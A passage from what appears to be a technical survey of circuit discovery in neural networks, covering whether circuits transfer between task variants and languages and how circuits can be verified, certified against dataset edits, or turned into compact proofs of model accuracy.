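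*Comparing across possible worlds*, the fourth post, tried to break such a tie in the network trained with noise. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency (the subcircuit can restore the behaviour) and necessity (disrupting the subcircuit removes it). Only tests of the neurons outside each subcircuit set one apart. It scored highest on completeness, which requires that the outside neurons cannot restore the behaviour by themselves, and on independence, which requires that disrupting those neurons does not remove it. But versions of this subcircuit with the same neurons and different edges remained tied, so even in a network of a few neurons, these tests could identify the subcircuit's neurons but not its edges.

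### The failed transfers between task variants

The broad transfer between frequency bands seems to conflict with Rai and colleagues' comparison, in which only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants transferred both ways. One reason for the difference is that word frequency does not alter the steps of a copying task, while a third person in an IOI sentence may require an extra comparison. Another is that Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how often the circuit's top answer was correct, whereas Rai and colleagues measured normalised logit differences. A circuit can lose much of its logit difference and still rank the right answer first, so circuits often appear to transfer better when measured by accuracy.

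Circuit size can also affect the result. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit 5% of the model's edges, while ACDC lets the size vary with the prompts. Suppose a model uses the same 12 edges on two kinds of prompts but relies on them to different degrees, and the search can keep only 10. For each kind of prompt, the search drops a different pair of edges that matter little there. If each circuit then lacks edges that matter a lot on the other kind of prompt, transfer fails in both directions even though the mechanism is the same.

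Size had a large effect on the copying circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG to the size of the ACDC circuits in Pythia-1.4B, its circuits were correct on 2% of prompts from their own band and 5% from other bands. With five times as many edges, the figures were 60% and 58%. ACDC's circuits for rarer words were somewhat larger than its circuits for common words. They reached 92.1% on common words, while the circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The high average transfer in this model hides this asymmetry, some of which may arise because rarer words are harder to copy. In the agreement task, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

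The 86 pairs that transferred only one way are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Limited circuit size is a less convincing explanation for the largest failures, because a circuit with 5% of the edges was large enough for two unrelated tasks. In those cases, the missing edges must have scored very low on the discovery prompts. The model may not have used these edges on those prompts, or they may have belonged to an OR gate that a gradient method could not detect.

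A test like the one in the positive control could help determine whether the sharp failure on the eighth item of a list in Qwen reflects a different mechanism. A researcher would disable the parts specific to the eighth-item circuit in the full model and ask about the first item, then do the reverse. If disabling each circuit's specific parts harmed only answers about that circuit's item, Qwen would have two separable mechanisms. If disabling either set alone did little but disabling both harmed answers about both items, the circuits would more likely be two halves of one redundant mechanism.

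## Do language models use the same circuit for a task in different languages?

Translating a prompt can change every token while leaving the task the same, so it is a harder test of a circuit than most changes of wording or format within English. Researchers who report that a model uses the same circuit in two languages may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Test | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
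| The same heads matter | Patch or ablate each head in both languages and compare the effects | What the heads do, and how they connect |
| The heads attend alike | Compare which words each head attends to | What the head copies from those words |
| An internal state is interchangeable | Take a state, or a direction within it, from one language and insert it into a run in the other | How the model arrived at the state |
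| One language's circuit is faithful in the other | Run the circuit found on Spanish prompts on English ones, with everything else ablated | The steps inside the circuit, if different steps give the same output |

The list runs roughly from the weakest meaning to the strongest, but a stronger meaning doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a model could use different heads for two languages and still produce interchangeable states late in the network.

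### Which heads matter

The broadest comparison, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), covers subject–verb agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). The prompts follow the pattern "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", translated into each language. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the tested contrasts, as in Spanish "hablo", "hablas", "habla". It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and English adds an ending only in the third-person singular.

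For each contrast, such as "I" against "he", they used 50 pairs of prompts. For each attention head, they started from the run on the patch input, restored only that head's clean output, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the clean answer. The results form a map of which heads matter. They then correlated the absolute values of two languages' maps in the same model.

They measured the movement in two ways. Let y be the right verb form for the clean prompt, y′ the right form for the patch input, and L(y) the logit of y. Then

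target-logit recovery = L_restored(y) − L_patch(y)

minimal-pair recovery = (Δ_restored − Δ_patch) / (Δ_clean − Δ_patch), where Δ = L(y) − L(y′)

If Δ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the patch input, and restoring one head raises it to −1.5, that head's minimal-pair recovery is 1.5/6 = 0.25. This measure isolates the choice between two verb forms, so it works only for languages that distinguish them. Target-logit recovery also works for Swedish, where the same word is correct for both prompts.

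Under minimal-pair recovery, the maps for pairs of conjugating languages had an average correlation of 0.588. The average ranged from 0.504, when the heads had to restore "we" in place of "they", to 0.689, when they had to restore "you" in place of "I". Individual comparisons varied a lot (standard deviation 0.32). Under target-logit recovery, the correlations between conjugating languages were lower and more variable, but still well above those between a conjugating and a non-conjugating language.

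Some heads matter in almost every task, so the baseline for these correlations should be the correlation between unrelated tasks, not zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline in *The Same But Different*, which compared IOI in English and Chinese in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They counted how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. The correlation between the counts was 0.72 for English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 for English IOI and an unrelated English task. Gidi and colleagues measured importance differently, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. The highest achievable correlation is probably below 1, since two samples of prompts in the same language would give slightly different maps.

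English is the intermediate case in the 29-language study. In all six models, its maps were more similar to those of the conjugating languages when the prompt involved the third-person singular ("speak" against "speaks") than when it did not. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether languages require the same grammatical operation than on which languages they are. But the measure may account for part of the effect. When "I" and "you" both call for "speak", there is no ending to restore, so the map records only small changes in the model's confidence in one word. Such maps could correlate poorly with Spanish ones because they contain little signal. The same applies to Chinese and the Scandinavian languages.

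A better test of language-specific parts is to remove them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this in Qwen2-0.5B with prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" but Chinese repeats the same verb. In English, ablating the MLP layers from layer 20 onwards reduced how often the model preferred the past form to the present form from 97% to 47%. The share of prompts on which the right verb was the top answer fell from 58% to 18% in English, but only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese. A group of heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. The model therefore seems to use a shared copying mechanism and, in English, an additional step for the ending. The Chinese evidence is weaker because the model's top answer was wrong on about three-quarters of those prompts even before the ablation.

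In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish that require two facts, such as what the capital is of the country the tennis player Rod Laver comes from. They scored each head by its importance for finding the intermediate answer (Australia) and for the whole question, minus its importance when the question names Australia. Heads that ranked high in all five languages formed a shared pool. The researchers then searched the remaining heads for pools specific to Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

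The language-specific pools barely overlapped, with an average overlap of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. This is weaker evidence for separate circuits than it seems, because the procedure had already removed every head that all five languages shared. The pools are also small. Llama's contain 8 to 31 of its 5,120 heads, compared with 70 in the shared pool.

Ablation gives a better idea of how much each model relies on shared and language-specific heads. Ablating the shared pool raised the negative log-probability of the right answer by 0.84 to 2.07, depending on the model and language. A rise of 2.07 makes the right answer about eight times less probable. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Ablating a language's own pool raised it by 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama and by 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen, so Qwen relies more on language-specific heads. However, Kim and colleagues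 report the effect of ablating each language's pool only on that language. Showing that the Korean pool serves only Korean would require ablating it on Japanese and Spanish questions too, as in the test for separate mechanisms within one language.

### What the heads attend to

A head that matters in two languages could still function differently in each. Gidi and colleagues therefore took the heads that ranked among the 20 most important in both languages of a pair and measured how each head divided its attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Between conjugating languages, these attention profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93.

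The similarity of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because profiles made up of only three attention shares have little room to differ. In conjugating languages, the important heads give on average 29% of their attention to the pronoun and 69% to the other tokens. In non-conjugating languages, they give 18% and 76%. Gidi and colleagues call this contrast stark, yet the two average profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Averaging makes profiles more alike, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the 0.98 suggests that two unrelated heads might also score highly. Comparing each head with other important heads in the second language would show whether 0.93 is unusual.

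The evidence about roles is more specific for IOI, because the behaviour of each type of head had already been described in GPT-2 small. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used patching to find the important heads in BLOOM, then checked each one for that behaviour. BLOOM used mostly the same duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads in English and Chinese.

They also compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese-only model of the same architecture, and found heads with much the same roles in both. The two models were trained separately and have no heads in common, so this shows that they learned similar algorithms, not that they share a circuit. The algorithms differ in one respect. GPT-2 small has negative name mover heads, whereas the Chinese model has a head that reads directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the logit of the repeated name.

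Even a head that plays the same role in two languages may rely on different information in each. Franco and colleagues applied their tracing method, ACC++, to IOI prompts in four languages. The circuits reused components across languages, but the signals that caused the heads to attend where they did were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. A map of important heads cannot detect differences in these signals because it records only how much each head matters.

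### Moving a state between languages

Researchers can directly test the information in a model's internal state by inserting the state from a run in one language into a run in another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) did this for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. In their English sentences, a relative clause follows a subject such as "the executive", and the model must choose between "has" and "have". They generated Spanish sentences in the same style.

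Patching pointed to the same heads in both languages. Head 13.7 (layer 13, head 7) had the largest effect at the final token. Head 17.4 also helped, while head 17.7 worked against the right answer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà computed the principal components of head 13.7's outputs, the directions along which those outputs vary most. The first component clearly separated singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the MLP layer that follows takes this signal as input and promotes words such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "has" when it is negative.

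They then took the direction found on English sentences, d_English, and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences, or subtracted it:

new output = old output ± α · d_English

where α sets the strength, which they chose on a separate set of examples. Adding the direction made the model prefer the plural verb after a singular Spanish subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same. The experiment shows that later layers can use the English number signal in Spanish. It doesn't show that the earlier layers work out the number in the same way.

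The MLP at layer 17 contributes much more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons activates only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. So the model uses the same number signal in both languages, but turns it into a verb partly through different neurons.

In Gemma 2 2B, head 19.3 has a similar role. Steering with the English direction completely flipped the Spanish prediction for plural subjects, but for singular ones it only reduced the model's preference for the correct verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested only Gemma models and two languages, and English and Spanish are fairly closely related. Franco and colleagues found language-specific signals, which suggest that steering with a direction from another language might fail for other tasks or more distant languages.

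In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested more distant languages by tracing how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They described the computation in terms of features, which are readable units that a simpler network learns from the model's activations. They divided the computation into three parts: the operation (find an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer.

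The researchers tested this division by changing one part at a time. When they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. Inserting features for "hot", also from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in that same language. Replacing the features for the prompt's language changed the language of the answer. These swaps are good evidence that the model can use the same states in all three languages, though the synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activations. It took effect at about four times the features' normal level, and the researchers used six times.

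The three circuits were not identical. Of the 27 features in their multilingual parts, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every prompt. English also seemed to be the default, because the shared features for "large" acted more directly on the English word than on the French or Chinese one.

To see how common such features are, the researchers measured the overlap between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active in its translation. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This measure covers many topics, but it is weaker evidence about circuits than the swaps are, because a feature can be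 active without affecting the output. Gidi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and the similarity of agreement heads. Both results could be true, since larger models might share more concepts across languages without sharing more of their grammatical processing.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the study of opposites in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with six words in nine languages. It found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language and tens that encode the word's meaning. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, while the language neurons were spread throughout the model and were most common at the end. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the proportion of English in the training data and found that shared representations formed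 even when no language dominated, so a model can share representations across languages without first translating everything into English.

By contrast, *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found a steady amount of language-specific information in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. It compared translations of the same sentences and checked whether the model's state for each translation was closest to the average state for its language. The two findings are compatible, because a state can carry meaning along some directions and language along others. They suggest that swapping a single direction, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did, is a cleaner test than swapping a whole state, which would also carry over the original language.

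### What correct answers leave out

Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model produced the right verb form. They also required the two forms to differ only in their last token, and dropped any combination of model and language with fewer than 50 prompts left. Five of the original 34 languages (Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh) dropped out entirely. Selecting correct answers makes sense because errors can have many causes and would obscure how the model succeeds. But the selection also removes the prompts and languages on which the model is most likely to do something different.

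An experiment on arithmetic shows how this can exaggerate sharing. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They kept the wrong answers. To do so, they needed a measure that did not depend on the right answer, so they compared the model's own answers to a problem and to its opposite, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22:

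m(z) = log P(a | z) − log P(a′ | z)

Here a is whatever the model answers to the sum, a′ is whatever it answers to the subtraction, and z is the prompt. They estimated how much each MLP neuron at the last token contributes to this preference and called the top 1% the circuit. This circuit is therefore a list of neurons, without the edges that circuits in other studies have.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Models in which correct answers relied significantly more on the digit circuit |
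|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 12 of 13 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 11 of 13 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 9 of 13 |

The median accuracy on digits was 87.4%. Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005, so all three overlaps are well above chance, though most neurons in each circuit are still different. The model almost always got problems written in words wrong when it made little use of the digit circuit. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit more, but it still often failed.

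If a researcher had kept only the correct answers, the median model's Italian sample would contain about one in 15 of the problems, those on which the model relied most on the shared neurons. The researcher would then conclude that the model does arithmetic with the same neurons in both formats, which would be roughly true of the problems it solves but misleading about Italian arithmetic in general. Gidi and colleagues studied a different task, so this doesn't show that their figures are too high, but the same bias could affect them.

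Kim and colleagues also tested whether the shared mechanism was available when a model failed. They took questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the shared heads. This corrected between 37% and 52% of the failures in Llama and between 12% and 35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. In many of these cases, the model apparently had the knowledge and the shared heads, but the heads' contribution did not determine the answer. The heads' outputs were almost as large on failures as on successes, so the heads were not simply less active when the model failed.

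### The missing test

None of these studies ran one language's whole circuit on another language with the rest of the model ablated. De Varda and colleagues came closest. They gave a model the subtraction in words, replaced the activations of the digit circuit's neurons with their values on the addition in words, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its answer to the addition. It moved further on problems that the model solved in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. But the inserted values came from a run of the full model, so the circuit did not have to compute them. They also reported how the effect related to accuracy, not how closely the circuit matched the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, they showed that the circuit for each format predicts which problems the model gets right in every other format, such as from Spanish to Italian, but they used estimated importance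 and did not run the circuit.

The method for the full test already exists. Rai and colleagues used it to swap circuits between variants of a task in English, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses it to swap circuits between different tasks. A test of a Spanish circuit on English would use English for both the clean and patch inputs, with the English circuit's score as the baseline.

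Applying a circuit to another language raises two problems that don't arise between most English templates. First, word order differs, so a circuit that specifies token positions has to define them by role, such as "the subject". Second, some contrasts exist in only one of the languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues could not compute a logit difference between past and present verbs in Chinese, because the two forms are the same. A test on that task would need KL divergence, and a patch input that changes the verb instead of the tense.

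Existing results suggest that whether a circuit transfers between two languages may depend on which one it was found in. An English circuit for the past tense should contain the copying heads that are also needed in Chinese, so it might work in Chinese, but a Chinese circuit need not include the late MLP layers that produce the English ending. For agreement in Gemma 2B, an English circuit might leave out the layer-17 neuron that promotes plural verbs in other languages. In Spanish, it could then carry the correct number signal but still give the correct verb too low a score.

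## Can circuits be found with guarantees beyond the sampled prompts?

A circuit can match its model on every sampled prompt, in every language tested, and still fail on the next one. A percentile bound limits how often the circuit fails on prompts from the same source, but it allows rare failures. Researchers have developed three kinds of guarantee that cover cases nobody sampled. The first is that a circuit and its model agree at every point in a region of inputs. The second is that small changes to the discovery data would not change which components the search selects. The third is a minimum accuracy for the model itself, proved using an explanation of the model.

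### Agreement throughout a region

Hadad and colleagues, who work with image models, start from a few images. Around each image x they draw a ball, which contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the pixels of x. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 lets each pixel change by up to 1% of the full range. A circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z; α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the balls

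where f_G(z) is the model's output, f_C(z; α) is the circuit's output when fixed values α replace everything outside it, and δ is the tolerance. A circuit is patching-robust if

|f_C(x; α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every starting image x and every α that the model produces on some image in the balls.

Input robustness varies the clean input and fixes the replacement values. Patching robustness fixes the clean input and varies the replacement values.

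To prove either property, they use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden condition on the output. It tries to prove that no input in the region meets the condition, or to find one that does, but it may run out of time before doing either. It calculates limits on each neuron's value over the whole region, layer by layer, instead of testing inputs one by one. For example, if neurons a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between −1 and 1. If a and b always rise together, the true range is narrower, and the verifier may have to split the problem into smaller cases to prove it.

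Verifiers expect a single network, but faithfulness involves two. The solution for input robustness has three steps:

1. Copy the network, and in the copy replace everything outside the circuit with the fixed values α.
2. Join the original and the copy into one larger network that sends the same image to both.
3. Ask the verifier whether any image in the balls makes their outputs differ by more than δ.

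For patching robustness, the copy half of the joined network receives the starting image x, and the original half receives an image z from the ball. The original's activations on z replace the copy's activations outside the circuit. The verifier then compares the copy's output with the model's normal output on x.

Hadad and colleagues use this test in a greedy search similar to ACDC, but their search removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the model throughout the region.

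### What the verified circuits look like

They ran the search on four small networks, usually with three images of the same class for each circuit. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test that checked only those images, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits were input-robust. Both searches used zero ablation.

| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Verified circuit: size | Verified circuit: search time |
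|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper gives 31 neurons for MNIST, but the layers it lists add up to 34.) The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average. All the verified circuits are robust because the search removes a component only when it can prove the removal is safe. Their size is more informative, since robustness required only about one to three extra components.

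The ordinary circuits had an easy test to pass because the search used no altered images. A search that also tried a few hundred images from each ball might have closed some of the gap without a verifier. The low percentages also don't show how common the failures are, because one image beyond the tolerance makes a circuit count as not robust.

These experiments use small balls of inputs, and larger balls need larger circuits. On MNIST, the verified circuits averaged 14.5 neurons at a radius of ε = 0.005, 15.8 at 0.01 and 28.8 at 0.05. A circuit that keeps about 29 of 34 neurons explains little, although no ordinary circuit was robust at the 0.05 radius.

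The result also depends on which of the model's outputs the circuit must match. In the main classification experiments, only the score for the correct class had to stay within δ of the model's (2 logits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 5 for GTSRB). A circuit can meet this condition and still predict a different class, because the other scores are not constrained. Hadad and colleagues therefore tried two other criteria on MNIST. When the correct class had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. When all ten scores had to stay within 4 logits of the model's, only 6% of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the verified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons.

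Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the test for patching robustness. The verified circuits were about as large, but on CIFAR-10 they contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they were hardly simpler than the model. The reported percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 comparisons on which the verifier ran out of time.

### When the greedy search stops too early

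A proof of agreement doesn't show that the circuit is as small as possible. For example, a network that adds three parts, x, −x and x, outputs x. Removing any one part changes the output, so the greedy search keeps all three, even though removing the first two together would leave the output unchanged.

The search fails here because the third part is a faithful circuit by itself but stops being faithful when the first part is added. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components can never break a faithful circuit. With a monotonic test, the greedy search ends with a circuit from which no component or group can be removed without making it unfaithful. Ordinary tests of language-model circuits are not monotonic. For instance, adding the negative name mover heads to an IOI circuit can push its logit difference away from the model's.

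They prove that a test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness together and meets two further conditions. The region for the replacement values must include the region for the clean input, and any mixture of activations from two inputs must also occur on some single input. The second condition is hard to meet in a deep network because the activations in early layers determine those in later ones.

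A circuit that cannot be reduced may still be larger than a different faithful circuit. Finding small groups of components that every faithful circuit must draw from gives a lower bound on circuit size. For example, suppose that removing components 1 and 2 together from the full network breaks the match, and so does removing 3 and 4 together. Under a monotonic test, every faithful circuit then needs at least one component from each pair, so it has at least two components. On MNIST, some circuits found by greedy search were the same size as such a lower bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed the test.

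### Certifying which components are selected

Verification doesn't address the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in circuit discovery. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with this by rerunning circuit discovery on many random subsets of the data:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p_del.
2. Run any circuit-discovery method on what remains, and repeat with 1,000 random subsets.
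3. For each component, estimate how often the method selects it.
4. Keep the component if this frequency is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, with enough statistical confidence. If the frequency is below 1 − τ, certify that the component is out. Otherwise, leave it undecided, which also excludes it from the circuit.

The certified decisions hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

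r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces r examples. A random subset contains none of them with probability p_del^r, and discovery then gives the same result as before. The replacement can therefore change a component's selection frequency by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component whose frequency starts above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

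For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is 5.67, which rounds down to r = 5. After five replacements, a component's frequency that started above 0.95 can't fall below 0.95 − (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 0.54. After six, it could fall to 0.48, and the component could lose its majority.

The paper's theorem states that a certified component would pass the threshold again on the edited dataset, but the proof shows only that it would keep a majority. For example, at a frequency of 0.54, the component would be undecided, and the procedure would leave it out of the new circuit. An undecided component has no guarantee and could enter the circuit after an edit.

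Stability can also mean that relevant evidence doesn't change the circuit. The edges from a second "Mary" have no role in the original IOI prompts, so the procedure might certify that they are excluded. With r = 9, adding nine DoubleIO prompts would then be guaranteed not to produce a majority for including those edges, even though the model uses them on DoubleIO prompts.

### Higher accuracy on shifted images

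Certified circuits still have to be tested separately on new kinds of input. Anani and colleagues did this with ResNet-101, an image classifier. They found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from 50 images each, with τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. These settings give a radius of only one edit. The ordinary circuits in the table come from the same discovery method without certification.

| Test images | Full model: accuracy | Ordinary circuits: accuracy | Certified circuits: accuracy | Share of components, ordinary | Share of components, certified |
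|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

The certified circuits were also more accurate on ImageNet-O, but accuracy is harder to interpret there because the dataset's objects fall outside ImageNet's categories. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points, so the large gains are specific to the ResNets.

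These accuracies show that the circuits recognise their classes well, but the same figures are evidence against the circuits as explanations of the model. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits classify 94% of the images correctly and the model only 7%, so the two must disagree on at least 87%. Anani and colleagues suggest that the excluded components respond to misleading cues, such as the hands and wrists that often appear in pictures of digital watches. If so, those components contribute to the model's failures, and an explanation of those failures must include them.

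The accuracy measure also favours small circuits. The crocodile circuit was tested only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. Removing components that support other classes can therefore raise the score even if it makes the circuit worse at telling animals apart.

The other experiments used GPT-2 small and three tasks: IOI, a harder version of IOI with longer prompts, and a variant of greater-than in which the answer is the following year. On ordinary prompts, the best certified and uncertified circuits all scored 100%, but the certified ones were smaller. For IOI, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the uncertified one. The figures were 12.5% compared with 20% for the harder version, and 1% compared with 4% for the greater-than variant.

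On prompts with added distractions, certification helped most clearly on the harder IOI task, where the certified circuit scored 91%, the uncertified circuit 85% and the full model 79%. The test had only 100 prompts, and the researchers chose the certification settings that scored best on each test set, so some of the six-point advantage may be due to that choice. The certified circuit also matches the full model's accuracy less closely than the uncertified one does.

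The certified radii for these tasks range from 8 to 59 edits in sets of 100 prompts, but the largest are hard to interpret. To reach a radius of 42 or more, the researchers deleted each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per subset on average and none in about 37% of subsets (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A component must be selected in more than 85% of the runs, so the result depends on what the method does with an empty subset. The radius of 9 for the ordinary IOI task is easier to interpret, because each subset there contains about five prompts.

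Certification takes little compute. In the vision experiments, the researchers scored the components once for each image and reused the scores in every subset. With 1,000 subsets, finding a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 seconds for an ordinary one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A region of inputs and a discovery dataset both leave out most inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a bound that covers every input to a model, though only for very small models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and copies whatever it attends to.

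The model has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but requires no understanding of how it works. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that use the explanation. Each proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

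| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the head's preference for larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input (5, 20, 60, 12), it checks sequences made of 60, 12 and 5, and sequences made of 60, 12 and 20. An attention head's output is a weighted average, so if the model answers "60" on all of these simpler sequences, it must also answer "60" when 5 and 20 occur together. If the model fails on one of them, the proof counts the original input as an error, even though the model may get it right. This is one reason the bound is below the true accuracy.

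For the parts of the model that an explanation leaves out, a proof has to assume the most harmful values, whereas mean ablation uses average ones. Shorter proofs make more of these worst-case assumptions. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 to the right answer and another contributes 0 when the largest number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Together they always contribute 10. A proof that bounds each part separately has to assume 0 for both, because it doesn't account for the fact that the same number determines both contributions. Correcting for this raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with roughly the same number of operations.

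The tightness of the bound partly indicates how good the explanation is. The sub-cubic proofs approximate the attention pattern by a single direction that represents the size of a number. Bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to this approximation, even when the proofs were equally long. But a loose bound can result from a wasteful proof as well as a poor explanation, and brute force gives a perfect bound with no explanation. A researcher therefore has to consider proof length and tightness together.

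These proofs bound how often the model is wrong when every sequence is equally likely. They don't show whether a subgraph gives the same output as the model, which is what a faithfulness test measures. An accuracy bound of 95.3% also doesn't identify which inputs the model may get wrong.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of the internal causes of a model's behavior. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jason Gross and others later studied networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements, such as addition on a clock face. These networks are still far simpler than language models. Gross and colleagues found that small errors build up quickly even within one layer. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude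 larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine.

### The cost of searching and verifying

Finding a small circuit with a guarantee takes a lot of computation because the search needs many tests and each test may be slow. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest faithful circuit is intractable in general, meaning that no method is likely to solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. This result is about the hardest cases, so circuits in trained networks could be easier to find, though researchers can't assume that they are.

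Weaker goals need far fewer tests. Adolfi and colleagues gave a method for finding a circuit with at least one component that it needs to match the model. The method lists the components in a fixed order and tries removing the first half. If the remaining circuit still matches the model, the method tries removing more components, and if not, it tries removing fewer. The table shows how many tests each goal would take for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, and how long the tests would take in total at 45 seconds each, the limit that Hadad and colleagues set for most of their verifier's queries.

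| Goal | Tests needed | Time at 45 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| At least one edge is indispensable | About 15 | 11 minutes |
| One greedy pass over all edges | 32,491 | 17 days |
| Every single edge is indispensable | Up to 528 million | About 750 years |

For GPT-2 small, 45 seconds would not be enough. Verification is intractable in the worst case, even for networks of simple piecewise-linear units. Judging by their listed layers, the largest of the four verified networks has about 270,000 parameters, hundreds of times fewer than GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues report that current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters but still have major difficulties with transformers. Ladner and Althoff's formal bounds for GPT-2 apply to replacements for a single layer, whereas a circuit spans the whole model.

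### Why text has no obvious ball

Larger verifiers alone would not extend the image results to text. An image stays much the same when every pixel changes by 1%, and all the images in between are possible inputs. Text consists of separate tokens, so a small ball around one token's vector would contain no other token. A ball large enough to include both "Mary" and "Sarah" would also contain countless vectors that no text can produce, as Ladner and Althoff's regions did.

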